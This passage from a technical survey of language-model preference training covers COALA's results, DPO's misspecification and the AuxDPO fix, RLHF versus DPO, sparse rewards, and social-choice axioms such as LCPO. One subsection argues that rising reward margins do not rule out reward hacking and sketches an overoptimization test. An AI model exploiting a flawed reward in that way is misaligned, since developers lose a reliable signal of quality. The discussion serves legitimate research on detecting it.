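| Mistral-7B, IMDb | 24.88 | 24.30 | 17.58 | 8.42 |
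| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 20.84 | 17.68 | 16.04 | 6.18 |

COALA leads in every row, but in three of them its lead over DPO is below one point. On Llama with EduFeedback, DPO is ahead without the length adjustment, by 38.53% to 38.20%. The paper reports variation between runs of about 0.1 points there after the adjustment, but that does not include the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of prompts. The appendix mentions averaging over twenty questions per judge. If that applies to these figures, a win rate of 40% has a standard error of about 11 points.

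COALA compares less well on other benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers, COALA had the highest score outright in six of 15 settings, and the supervised model it started from did so in another six. On ArenaHard, a set of harder prompts, COALA scored within about a point of DPO on three of the four datasets and led by 4.5 points on the fourth, UltraFeedback.

The baselines compared with COALA may have been poorly tuned. The table of settings for supervised training, DPO and ORPO lists only one learning rate, 0.0002, although according to the paper, DPO typically needs a rate about ten times smaller than supervised training does. If the DPO runs used that rate, large steps could explain part of their instability. SimPO, another baseline, won no comparisons on two ArenaHard datasets, which Feng and Pilanci attribute to its sensitivity to such settings.

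The human study's results agree with AlpacaEval's. In a double-blind survey, 107 students and technology workers chose among four answers, all from versions of Llama-3.1-8B. On educational questions they chose COALA's answer 39.1% of the time and DPO's 28.8%. For film reviews the figures were 42.7% and 24.8%. Feng and Pilanci give 95% intervals of about ±9 points, calculated as if each person had made one choice. By the same calculation, the interval for the difference on educational questions is −5 to 26 points, so that difference is not statistically significant. The difference on film reviews is significant. Each category had only 25 questions, and results varied greatly among them. COALA won 65% of the votes for explaining what a sonata is, but lost to DPO on a question about the most valuable work of art.

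### What the savings depend on

The paper reports that COALA used 1,805 teraflops (trillions of operations) on Llama-3.1-8B, 17.6% of DPO's 10,253. These figures cannot be totals for the whole dataset, because 1,805 trillion operations would take an 8-billion-parameter model through only about two tokens per comparison. The ratio is more plausible, since COALA runs the language model only to extract features, whereas DPO also computes gradients through it. Both methods usually started from a supervised model, which took another 2,851 teraflops to train. Including that stage, COALA used about 36% as much computation as DPO.

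Most of this saving comes from freezing the backbone and would remain with a nonconvex head. Convexity may add to it by removing the need to search for good settings. Feng and Pilanci do not compare the final text with text produced using an ordinary network or a linear head on the same frozen features, so their results do not show how much the convex network contributes.

The classification results also leave the source of the quality gains unclear. On UltraFeedback, the first-phase classifier for Llama-3.1-8B was right only 57.7% of the time, where guessing would score about 50%. Yet guidance from the finished head raised the win rate from 7.4% to 20.6% and beat DPO. Classifying single responses is harder than ranking two answers to the same prompt, so 57.7% may understate how well the head can tell better answers from worse ones. The sampling procedure may also improve the text regardless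 of the head. The paper does not include a run with the same procedure and a random head, which would separate the two explanations.

### The expressiveness tradeoff

Feng and Pilanci guarantee that the convex head is optimal, but freezing the language model limits the expressiveness of the whole system, which "we trade for efficiency", they write in their conference slides, *COALA* (2026). They expect freezing to hurt more when the frozen features lack the information needed to tell good responses from bad, as might happen with subtle differences in creative writing, or when the task requires a deep change in how the model writes rather than a change of style or emphasis.

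Missing features are a case of class misspecification. When a task demands a different way of writing, the frozen model limits the policy instead, because even a perfect head could only choose among the tokens that model proposes. Feng and Pilanci argue that the trade is favourable for short, factual tasks such as tutoring and following concise instructions.

The first-phase accuracies are consistent with the concern about features. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy falls from 90.4% for film sentiment to 71.0% for tutoring and 57.7% for UltraFeedback, which covers the widest range of requests. But the datasets' labels also differ in clarity. In EduFeedback, the preferred response is the tutor's immediate reply, and the rejected one is a later reply from the same conversation. In one published example, a student asks how Baroque and Romantic music differ, and the rejected reply explains who led orchestras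 in the Classical period. Recognizing that a reply belongs to a different question is easier than judging which of two relevant answers is better. Feng and Pilanci acknowledge that this labeling rule measures directness and is not a general way to label preferences.

### Rising margins are not evidence against reward hacking

The paper's main evidence of stability is a set of training curves. COALA's reward margin, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, rises steadily, while DPO's fluctuates and sometimes falls. COALA's steady rise is unsurprising because its training problem is convex. When logistic regression fits a few output weights on fixed features, small enough steps lower the loss smoothly, and a lower loss usually means wider margins.

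The curves therefore show that optimization is working, which is an advantage over a method that needs careful tuning. They don't measure whether responses with higher scores are better. Earlier DPO experiments found no clear relation between training loss and win rate within a model size, and a greedy policy can fail even when a linear reward model is correct and perfectly fitted. The link between the curves and response quality is even weaker in COALA, because rescaling the scores during generation removes the size of the margins.

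Feng and Pilanci report no test of overoptimization. Their benchmarks measure quality without varying how strongly the head influences the text. Testing for it would mean raising the guidance scale step by step and having an independent judge rate the text at each step.

COALA might do well on such a test at its normal settings. It uses the head only to choose among likely tokens, and only at every fifth token, so it may optimize the text too weakly to exploit the head's errors much. This protection could disappear if a developer used the same head as the reward for reinforcement learning.

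## Restricting the policy or the reward: DPO and RLHF compared

RLHF trains a reward model and a policy, and a developer can restrict either one. DPO trains only a policy, which also serves as its reward model. Limiting what the policy can represent therefore also limits the rewards that DPO can learn, even if the developer never chose a reward class.

### DPO as a weighted projection

DPO's implicit rewards can match every true reward only if the policy is unrestricted. The space of possible rewards has one dimension for every prompt-response pair, but the implicit rewards of a language model with d weights form only a d-dimensional surface in that space, so the true reward will usually lie outside it.

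Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix it*, work out what DPO learns in that situation. They assume that people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that the data are so plentiful that observed win rates equal the true ones. DPO then chooses the implicit reward that minimizes

Σ n(x, y, y') KL(p* ‖ p_θ),

where n(x, y, y') is the number of times people compared y with y', p* is the true probability that y wins and p_θ is the probability that the policy's implicit reward predicts. The formula follows from the DPO loss, because the expected loss on a pair equals this KL divergence plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the surface of implicit rewards, and the counts determine the direction of the projection.

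If the true reward lies on the surface, every term can be zero at once, and the counts don't affect the solution as long as the comparisons connect all the responses. Otherwise, the solution trades errors on some pairs against errors on others, with more weight on the pairs that people compared more often. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions multiplies every term by the same factor, so the solution doesn't change.

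### Three responses and one policy weight

Gopalan and colleagues show how badly this can fail with one prompt, three responses and a policy with a single weight θ. The true reward is [1, 2, 0]. The policy's probabilities are proportional to [e^θ, e^(−θ), 1], and the reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives each response probability 1/3.

For example, the first response could be long, the second short and the third of medium length, with θ as a weight on length. People like the short response best and the medium one least. The policy can favour longer responses or shorter ones, but it cannot favour both the long and the short response over the medium one, as people do.

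The implicit reward of this policy is c[1, −1, 0] plus a constant, where c = βθ. DPO is therefore fitting a linear reward with one feature. The loss is convex, it has a single finite minimum, and the data are clean and unlimited. The only problem is that no value of c reproduces [1, 2, 0], as the three pairs show:

| Pair | True reward gap | Gap under the policy | Value of c that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
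| Long and short | −1 | 2c | −0.5 |
| Long and medium | 1 | c | 1 |
| Short and medium | 2 | −c | −2 |

If nearly all the comparisons are between the long and medium responses, c is about 1, so the learned reward is about [1, −1, 0], which ranks the short response last even though it is the best. With β = 10, θ is then about 0.1. The probability of the short response falls from 33.3% to 30.1%, and the expected true reward falls from 1.000 to 0.968. With β = 1, the expected true reward falls to 0.845. The policy correctly favors the long response over the medium one, but because it has only one weight, this also makes the short response less likely than the medium one.

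With equal counts, c is about −0.43, and the policy moves in the right direction. When people compare long with medium about 3.65 times as often as they compare each of the other pairs, so that these comparisons make up roughly 65% of the data, DPO does not move from the reference policy. Above that share, DPO makes the policy worse.

The next table gives results that Gopalan and colleagues calculated for two sets of counts, with β = 1. DPOP is a variant of DPO that penalizes lowering the probability of preferred responses.

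| Comparisons (long–short, short–medium, long–medium) | Method | θ | Probability of the best response | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | – | 0 | 33% | 1.00 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.40 | 21% | 0.90 |
| 5, 5, 50 | IPO | 0.10 | 30% | 0.97 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPOP | 0.10 | 30% | 0.97 |
| 5, 5, 50 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 51% | 1.20 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | −0.43 | 48% | 1.17 |
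| 10, 10, 10 | IPO | −0.10 | 37% | 1.03 |
| 10, 10, 10 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 51% | 1.20 |

IPO takes a smaller step than DPO in the same direction. Its finite target prevents infinite implicit rewards, but those are not the problem here.

Poor coverage, in the usual sense, isn't the problem either. The reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, so no policy can make any response more than three times as likely. Gopalan and colleagues note that earlier work had argued that such a limit is necessary for DPO to find the optimal policy, but the example shows that it isn't sufficient.

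The failure depends on how developers collect the pairs. If they drew both responses from this reference policy, the three pairs would be about equally common, the failure would disappear, and DPO would agree closely with RLHF. When the reward gaps are small, the KL divergence is nearly proportional to the squared error of the reward gap. Replacing the divergence with this squared error gives c = −0.5 for equal counts, which is also the RLHF solution for large β. The same holds for larger policy classes when both responses come from the reference policy, reward gaps are small and β is large. The risk of failure is greatest when the comparisons come from another source, as they often do.

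### What RLHF does with the same policy

Suppose a developer instead uses RLHF with a separate reward model that gives each response its own score. The reward model learns [1, 2, 0], up to a constant, whatever the counts are. The second stage then searches for the best θ under that reward.

If the reward model is accurate and policy training finds the optimum, the trained policy's expected reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. Setting θ = 0 gives the reference policy and incurs no KL penalty, so the best θ must do at least as well after subtracting its own penalty.

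When β is large, the optimal θ is small, so it can be approximated. A small θ raises the probability of the long response by about θ/3 and lowers that of the short one by the same amount, which changes the expected reward by about −θ/3. The KL penalty is about βθ²/3. The change in reward minus the penalty is largest at θ = −0.5/β. For β = 10 this gives −0.05, close to the exact optimum of about −0.053, where the expected reward is about 1.018.

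The medium response barely affects this calculation because, for small steps, θ does not change its probability. DPO, by contrast, uses the same weight to explain people's choices and to change the policy, so comparisons with the medium response influence the weight even though changing the weight barely changes that response's probability.

RLHF's advantage here comes entirely from its larger reward class. If RLHF's reward model were also restricted to c[1, −1, 0], it would learn c = 0.40 from the unbalanced data, and the best policy under that reward would be the one DPO finds.

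### How AuxDPO adds the missing freedom

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, that keeps DPO's single training stage. It adds an auxiliary variable δ(x, y) to the implicit reward of each response, so the loss on a comparison becomes

−log σ(implicit reward gap + δ(x, y) − δ(x, y')),

where y is the preferred response. Training adjusts θ and δ together. After training, only the policy remains and δ is no longer needed.

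If δ could take any value, it could explain all the choices by itself, and the policy would have no reason to change. AuxDPO therefore requires that

E[δ(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y|x)] = 0,

with the average taken over prompts and the reference policy's responses. The gradient is with respect to the policy's weights. This average is the rate at which a change in the weights would increase the expected value of δ. Setting it to zero means that δ can contain only the part of the reward that no small change to the policy could increase. RLHF would ignore that part too, at least for large β.

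In the example, the condition means that δ must be equal for the long and short responses. The true reward then splits neatly in two:

[1, 2, 0] = −0.5 × [1, −1, 0] + [1.5, 1.5, 0].

The second part, δ, accounts for people preferring both extremes to the middle, so the policy weight can fit the choice between long and short. Every comparison now fits exactly, so the counts no longer matter, and c is −0.5 in both halves of the table.

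The same argument works in general. When β is large, the policy's weights and the allowed values of δ can together represent every reward to a close approximation. Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO then finds the RLHF policy up to a small error. When β is not large, AuxDPO can fall short of that policy. In the example with β = 1, the exact RLHF solution has θ near −1.0 and an expected reward of 1.42, while AuxDPO stops at θ = −0.50 with an expected reward of 1.20. It achieves a little under 80% of the possible gain in the penalized objective.

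AuxDPO therefore adds expressivity to the reward without changing the policy class. In the theory, possible responses far outnumber weights, so the condition on δ leaves a lot of freedom. In the version for language models, however, δ has one entry for each response in the dataset, or two per comparison, and the weights usually far outnumber these entries. If the gradients for the responses are linearly independent, which is likely with so many weights, the only δ that meets the condition exactly on the data is zero.

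The implementation relaxes the condition by penalizing violations instead of forbidding them and, when the model is large, checking for them within each small batch. It also keeps each δ between −1 and 1 and includes a term that keeps δ away from zero. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a simpler effect, in which δ absorbs part of a comparison and the policy has less pressure to fit it. The experiments do not separate this effect from the one in the theory.

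### AuxDPO's results on language models

Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and two smaller models. In one setting, they trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest. In the other, they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on a benchmark the model had not seen. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B generated the correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options each.

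| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO beats DPO by about 12 points when the training data come from outside the benchmark and by about 5 points when they come from the benchmark itself. Training on UltraFeedback with DPO made the model worse in several subjects. In history, for example, accuracy fell from 38.1% to 32.6% with DPO but rose to 47.4% with AuxDPO.

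A second test used RewardBench 2, which contains prompts with preferred and rejected responses, to measure how often the policy gave the preferred response the higher probability. Training on UltraFeedback with DPO improved accuracy over the starting model by 14.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 14.1% for Llama-3.2-1B, but reduced it by 8.2% for Qwen3-0.6B. AuxDPO improved accuracy for all three models, by 32.4%, 43.3% and 18.4% respectively. AuxDPO did best in almost every setting, but IPO beat it when Llama-3.2-1B was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro (14.6% against 12.5%).

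The experiment most relevant to expressivity varied how much of the policy could change. Gopalan and colleagues trained the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the model's layers, with 20 random seeds for each configuration. For tests on the same benchmark, they also trained only the last layer, or only a small adapter inserted into it. Accuracy generally rose as more layers became trainable, with little gain beyond 75%. AuxDPO's advantage was also considerable with the two smallest configurations. One would expect this if a restricted policy class were distorting DPO's implicit reward, although training only a small part of the model also limits the policy directly.

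These results concern accuracy and don't show whether AuxDPO resists overoptimization, since none of the tests measures true quality as the policy moves further from the reference. AuxDPO also needs more memory than DPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, six of the eight processors used about 82 GiB each, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

### Four combinations of reward and policy classes

A comparison favours RLHF if it assumes the reward model can represent any reward function. Real reward models are limited too, and linear ones are more limited than most. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) had already compared the two methods for linear rewards and log-linear policies like the one in the example. Assuming perfect optimization, it bounds how far each method falls short of the optimal policy.

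*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* takes up the question of what happens when either class is too small. A class is realizable if it contains what the method is looking for, which for the reward class is the true reward and for the policy class is the policy that is optimal under that reward. With unlimited data and perfect optimization, there are four cases:

- If both classes are realizable, RLHF and DPO both find the optimal policy.
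- If only the reward class is realizable, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. It learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available, whereas DPO projects the reward onto the policy class, as in the three-response example.
- If only the policy class is realizable, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. The optimal policy's implicit reward matches the true one, so it minimizes the DPO loss. RLHF learns a wrong reward and then optimizes it faithfully.
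- If neither class is realizable, either method can win.

The three-response problem can illustrate all four. The table below gives the expected true reward for β = 1 and the unbalanced counts of 5, 5 and 50. The "Length" model has only the feature [1, −1, 0]. The "Short answer" model has only the feature [0, 1, 0], so it can raise or lower the short response relative to the other two but cannot distinguish between those two.

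| Reward class | Policy class | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Unrestricted | Length | 1.42 | 0.90 |
| Length | Unrestricted | 0.90 | 1.58 |
| Length | Length | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Short answer | Length | 1.39 | 0.90 |
| Length | Short answer | 0.82 | 1.51 |

The reference policy scores 1.00, so any score below 1.00 means that training made the policy worse. In the last three rows, neither the policy class nor the reward class can represent its target, so the outcome depends on which restriction does less damage.

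The reward with only the short-answer feature does nearly as well as the unrestricted one. It wrongly gives the long and medium responses equal scores, but this also means that the 50 comparisons between those responses have no effect on its weight, so they cannot distort the score it gives the short answer. The reward with only the length feature has the same number of weights, and its loss is just as convex, yet it makes the policy worse than no training.

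In the fourth row, the reward class and the policy's implicit rewards coincide, so RLHF and DPO have the same error and RLHF's extra stage gains nothing. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows that online DPO, which collects new comparisons as the policy changes, can beat both methods here. This is possible under the projection because new comparisons change the counts, and these determine the learned reward when the class is too small. In the example, pairs drawn from the initial policy would be about equally common, so the first updates would favour the short answer.

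The examples in the two papers differ in how badly DPO fails. According to Gopalan and colleagues, the earlier paper's example relies on a degenerate, symmetric reward and leaves the DPO policy at the reference. In their own example, the policy can get worse, depending on the counts.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a failure that has a different cause and also affects IPO. If the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough, DPO can minimize its loss while still preferring that response. The paper's condition is that log(π_ref(y|x)/π_ref(y'|x)) is at most −1/β times the true reward gap, where y is the preferred response and y' the rejected one. The formula for π_r leads to the same condition, so a larger policy or reward class would not remove the problem, though a smaller β would.

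### When a sparse reward needs fewer comparisons

In the cases so far, restricting the reward has helped only by luck. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* also gives a case where it helps systematically. That case concerns estimation error rather than class misspecification.

Suppose the true reward is k-sparse, meaning that it is linear in d features but depends on only k of them. Fitting a separate reward model by searching for a reward with few nonzero weights gives a squared error of order (k log d)/n from n comparisons. In the paper's construction, the squared error of DPO is at least of order d/n, because the weights that DPO has to learn are not sparse.

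The reason lies in how language models write. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy produces it one token at a time, and it has to choose the first token before the rest exists. The optimal probability of a first token therefore depends on what is likely to follow it. For a first token a and a possible continuation b, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of a by a factor proportional to

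Σ_b π_ref(b|x, a) exp(r(x, a, b)/β).

Suppose the reward is 1 if a response ends with a source and 0 otherwise. A reward model can represent this with one feature, but the policy must also capture which openings tend to lead to a source. If the reference policy adds a source 90% of the time after one opening and 10% of the time after another, then with β = 1 the optimal policy's odds of choosing the first opening over the second are about 2.2 times the reference policy's. That factor can depend on any detail of the prompt or the opening that affects how the text continues, including many that don't affect the reward. The paper proves its result for a task of this kind with two-token responses.

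The policy in RLHF also has to learn which openings lead to good endings. It learns this by generating responses and scoring them with the reward model, which requires computation but no further human judgements, whereas DPO has to learn it from the comparisons.

The result applies only to sparse linear rewards. Zhu and colleagues' bound for an ordinary linear reward gives a squared error of order d/n, the same as the lower bound for DPO, so the gain comes from the additional assumption that most of the weights are zero.

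Fully exploiting that assumption requires solving a nonconvex problem. The estimator that achieves the k log d/n rate limits the number of nonzero weights directly, which in principle means searching every set of k features. There are nearly 10^54 such sets for 20 features out of 4,096. The convex alternative adds a penalty proportional to Σ|θ_j|, which tends to set weights exactly to zero, but the paper's guarantee for it is weaker, with an error of order √(k log d/n). The table compares the three rates for d = 4,096 and k = 20, without constants.

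| Comparisons | DPO, at least | Limit on nonzero weights, at most | Convex penalty, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.017 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | 0.041 | 0.0017 | 0.041 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0041 | 0.00017 | 0.013 |

With 10,000 comparisons, both sparse estimators have a clear advantage over DPO. At around 100,000, the convex estimator's guarantee is no better than DPO's lower bound, and beyond that the theorem no longer shows that the convex estimator is better. It may still be better in practice, since its guarantee is only an upper bound and estimators with this kind of penalty are known to achieve faster rates when the features are not too strongly correlated. The constants could move the 100,000 threshold considerably in either direction.

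Sparsity, unlike linearity, also depends on the coordinates used to describe the features. Rotating the feature space leaves the class of linear rewards unchanged, but a reward with weight 1 on a single feature out of 4,096 can then have weight 1/64 on every feature. The entries of a language model's last layer are not named properties like those in the driving experiments, so there is no particular reason to expect people's concerns to line up with a few of them. If they don't, a penalty on nonzero weights removes information that the reward needs.

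### From the theory to language models

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* also includes controlled experiments on GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter language model from 2019. The paper plots the results as curves and gives no table of values. The experiments illustrate the theory more than they measure the size of these effects, and results from a model of this size provide little evidence of how often each of the four cases occurs in current systems.

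If a developer trains a linear reward on a frozen backbone and then optimizes all the weights of a large language model against it, the reward class is much more restricted than the policy class. This is close to the case where only the policy class is realizable. In theory, with enough data covering the relevant responses, DPO should then do at least as well as RLHF, and RLHF would carry the linear reward's error into the policy. The low accuracy of the frozen 2-billion-parameter reward model in the earlier experiments suggests that this error can be substantial.

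The opposite arrangement, a large reward model and a policy trained only through a small adapter, is closer to the case that favours RLHF. When both are large networks of similar design, as is common, neither class is likely to be exactly realizable, and the theory does not predict which method will perform better.

The theory also assumes unlimited data in all four cases, and the order can change with few comparisons. A slightly wrong restricted reward may produce a better policy than DPO, because DPO's larger class has more estimation error. That depends on how well the restriction matches the true reward, which a developer cannot judge from its convexity or number of weights.

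## Linear rewards when annotators disagree

Most of the cases so far assume one true reward, so annotators who judge the same pair differently do so by chance. In practice, annotators also disagree because they want different things, such as a short answer or a thorough one. A reward model fitted to all their comparisons has to combine these preferences, as an election does. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, supplies standards for judging the result. One of the weakest is that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the reward should rank that response higher. A fitted linear reward can violate this standard where a more expressive one meets it.

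### Annotators as voters, responses as candidates

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study a version of the problem they call linear social choice. Annotators are voters, and responses are candidates with known feature vectors φ. Each annotator has private weights and ranks all the responses by the weighted sum of their features. An aggregation rule takes everyone's rankings and returns a single weight vector θ, which ranks the responses by θ·φ. This setting is easier than real preference learning because the rankings are complete and noiseless, and each annotator's preferences are exactly linear in the features.

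The combined reward must be linear too, which rules out most rankings when there are many responses and few features. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give a minimal example with three responses and one feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks the responses 2, 1, 0, and a negative weight ranks them 0, 1, 2. No weight puts the middle response first or last, so a linear reward can express only two of the six orderings. With ten responses on the line, it can express only two of more than 3.6 million. With d features, a linear reward can produce any ordering of up to d + 1 responses if their feature vectors are affinely independent, which for three responses means that the vectors don't lie on a line.

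Ge and colleagues ask whether a rule meets two conditions, or axioms:

- **Pareto optimality.** If every annotator prefers y to y', the reward ranks y above y'.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If some linear reward ranks every pair the way most annotators do, the rule returns that ranking.

In ordinary elections, where any ranking is possible, every standard voting method satisfies Pareto optimality, but only some satisfy majority consistency.

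### How a convex loss can overrule everyone

Most methods for fitting a reward minimize a sum of terms ℓ(r(y') − r(y)), one for each judgement in which someone preferred y to y'. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward fitted in this way can violate both axioms. The theorem covers any ℓ that somewhere falls below its value at zero and is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. The Bradley-Terry, hinge and exponential losses all meet these conditions.

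The proof starts with three responses, A, B and C, whose features are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C and the other 40% rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 60 to 40. No scores can reproduce these rates under Bradley-Terry, which would require A to beat C 69% of the time, so the fit has to compromise. Let a and b be the rewards of A and B relative to C. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives

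σ(a − b) + σ(a) = 1.2 and σ(b) = σ(a − b).

The second equation means that a = 2b, so the best rewards are evenly spaced, at about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. The first feature is also evenly spaced, at 2, 1 and 0. It can therefore produce these rewards alone, and the second feature gets a weight of zero.

The next step adds a near-copy of each response. The table uses the values from a simulation by Rawat (2026) in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Its last column gives the Bradley-Terry fit to complete, noiseless rankings.

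| Response | Features | Value to the 60%, weights (1, 1) | Value to the 40%, weights (−1, 0) | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| A′ | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.54 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.28 |
| B′ | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.28 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Both groups prefer C′ to C. The majority likes its higher second feature, and the minority likes its lower first feature. But the fitted weights are about (0.26, 0.02), so C′ gets the lower reward. The unanimous comparison pulls the weights in the right direction, but its feature difference is tiny, so it has little influence compared with the twelve comparisons between responses that are far apart. The fit also violates majority consistency, because a linear reward can produce the majority's ranking, yet the fitted ranking swaps its last two places.

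The published proof has a minor error. It gives the majority weights of (1, 1) but makes the second feature of C′ too small for the majority to prefer C′ to C. Nasipuri and colleagues point this out and note that it can be corrected, for instance by giving the majority a larger weight on the second feature. The values in the table also avoid the error.

The error in this example is very small. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.002 changes the odds between C and C′ by about 2%. If the copies were more than about 0.04 away from the originals, instead of 0.01, the fit would rank C′ correctly. But the same weights also determine the rewards of responses that nobody compared. For example, a new response with features (−1, 2) differs from C in the same direction as C′ but a hundred times as much. Both groups would value it 1 above C, yet its fitted reward is about 0.21 below C's. Under the optimal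 policy for β = 0.1, its odds relative to C would be about an eighth of what they are under the reference policy.

### What the restriction is responsible for

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when each response y has its own free reward r(y) and the comparisons are complete, Bradley-Terry ranks responses by their Borda score, the share of comparisons a response wins against randomly drawn alternatives. At the optimum, this share equals the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the alternatives z, which rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

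This ranking respects unanimity. If everyone prefers y to y', then anyone who prefers y' to a third response also prefers y to that response. So y does at least as well as y' against every other response, and it beats y' directly. A reward that could score each response independently would rank C′ above C.

Majority consistency can fail even when each response can receive any score. Suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C, and B to C. But A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so Bradley-Terry ranks B first. Restricting the reward class therefore causes the violations of Pareto optimality, but not all failures of majority consistency.

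Changing the loss does not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues show that a loss based only on which response the majority prefers satisfies majority consistency, but that every linear rule using only this information can violate Pareto optimality. The Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual judgements, respects unanimity when it can choose any ranking, but not always when it must choose a linear one.

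### LCPO: building the ranking one place at a time

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (LCPO). The Copeland score of a response is the number of other responses that it beats by majority. LCPO fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it takes the unranked response with the highest Copeland score for which some weight vector θ can

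- put that response in that place,
- keep the places already filled, and
- rank every unanimous pair correctly.

Each of these tests is a linear program, and ranking m responses takes at most about m² of them. Convexity is therefore still useful, although the rule no longer minimizes a single convex loss. In the six-response example, the Copeland scores follow the majority's ranking, which is linear, so LCPO returns that ranking.

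In Rawat's simulation, annotators from the two groups made noisy judgements. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, Bradley-Terry violated both axioms in all 30 runs, and LCPO violated neither. Bradley-Terry's violation rate rose toward 100% as the number of comparisons grew. But both methods most often ranked A first and left the minority equally badly off.

LCPO relies on each annotator's ranking being linear, which guarantees that at least one weight vector respects every unanimous preference. Nasipuri and colleagues note that without such a vector, LCPO cannot fill even the first place in its ranking. The rule also requires information on which preferences are unanimous and which response wins each majority vote. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this by sampling, or by fitting weights to each annotator's answers and using those weights to infer a complete ranking.

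LCPO has a further limitation for RLHF because the axioms concern only the order of the responses. Like noiseless comparisons, it leaves the size of the reward gaps relative to β undetermined. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and do not aim to outperform existing methods.

### Richer rewards and balanced comparisons

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) keeps the fitting method and changes either the reward class or the data. It also treats the voters as written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which some developers use to generate comparisons. Violating Pareto optimality then means that a response can get a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic.

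Their results on larger classes are negative. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree k, they construct k(k + 1) + 2 responses on which the Bradley-Terry fit violates both axioms, which means four responses for a linear reward, eight for a quadratic one and 112 for degree 10. They also prove that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer, any fixed number of neurons and a suitable limit on the weights. This construction uses 27 responses for two neurons and about 1.5 million for a hundred. Smaller counterexamples may exist, but in these proofs the number of responses grows with the expressivity of the class.

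Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure as the result of comparisons competing to determine a θ of limited length. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large reward gap in either direction incurs a high loss, so disagreement limits how long θ can be. Common directions of comparison, and comparisons with large feature differences, have the most influence on the direction of θ.

An explicit limit on the weights can cause the same failure with only one annotator. An annotator with weights (0.5, 1) who compares responses at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1) slightly prefers the third to the second. If θ must have length 1, the Bradley-Terry fit is close to (1, 0), which reverses that preference. A strong ridge penalty has the same effect, because it makes θ nearly proportional to the sum of the feature differences, here (2, 0). So the penalty that guarantees a unique optimum can reverse a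 preference that the unpenalized model could represent.

The budget explanation also suggests a remedy. Suppose the comparisons cover every direction in feature space equally and all feature differences have the same length. Then turning θ toward an annotator's weights, without changing its length, always lowers that annotator's loss. If θ ranked a unanimous pair wrongly, turning it in the direction that everyone favours would lower everyone's loss, so θ could not be optimal. Hollender and Kraiczy use this to prove that linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality in this setting, as long as at least two annotators have different weights. The proof needs both equal coverage of directions and equal lengths.

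Developers can equalize the lengths by dividing each feature difference z_i by its own length before fitting, which keeps the loss convex. This fixes the problem in the six-response example, where the fitted weights become about (0.1, 1.0) and C′ ranks above C. But it also gives a comparison between near-duplicates as much influence as one between very different responses, and judgements about near-duplicates are likely to be the noisiest. Covering thousands of feature directions evenly is harder still, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons it would take.

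Majority consistency can fail even with perfectly balanced data, but they question whether the axiom is desirable. If annotators fall into two groups, it requires the reward to adopt the larger group's weights. If one group's share grew from 49% to 51%, the reward would switch to that group's weights, even though a compromise might serve both groups better.

### Allowing small departures from linearity

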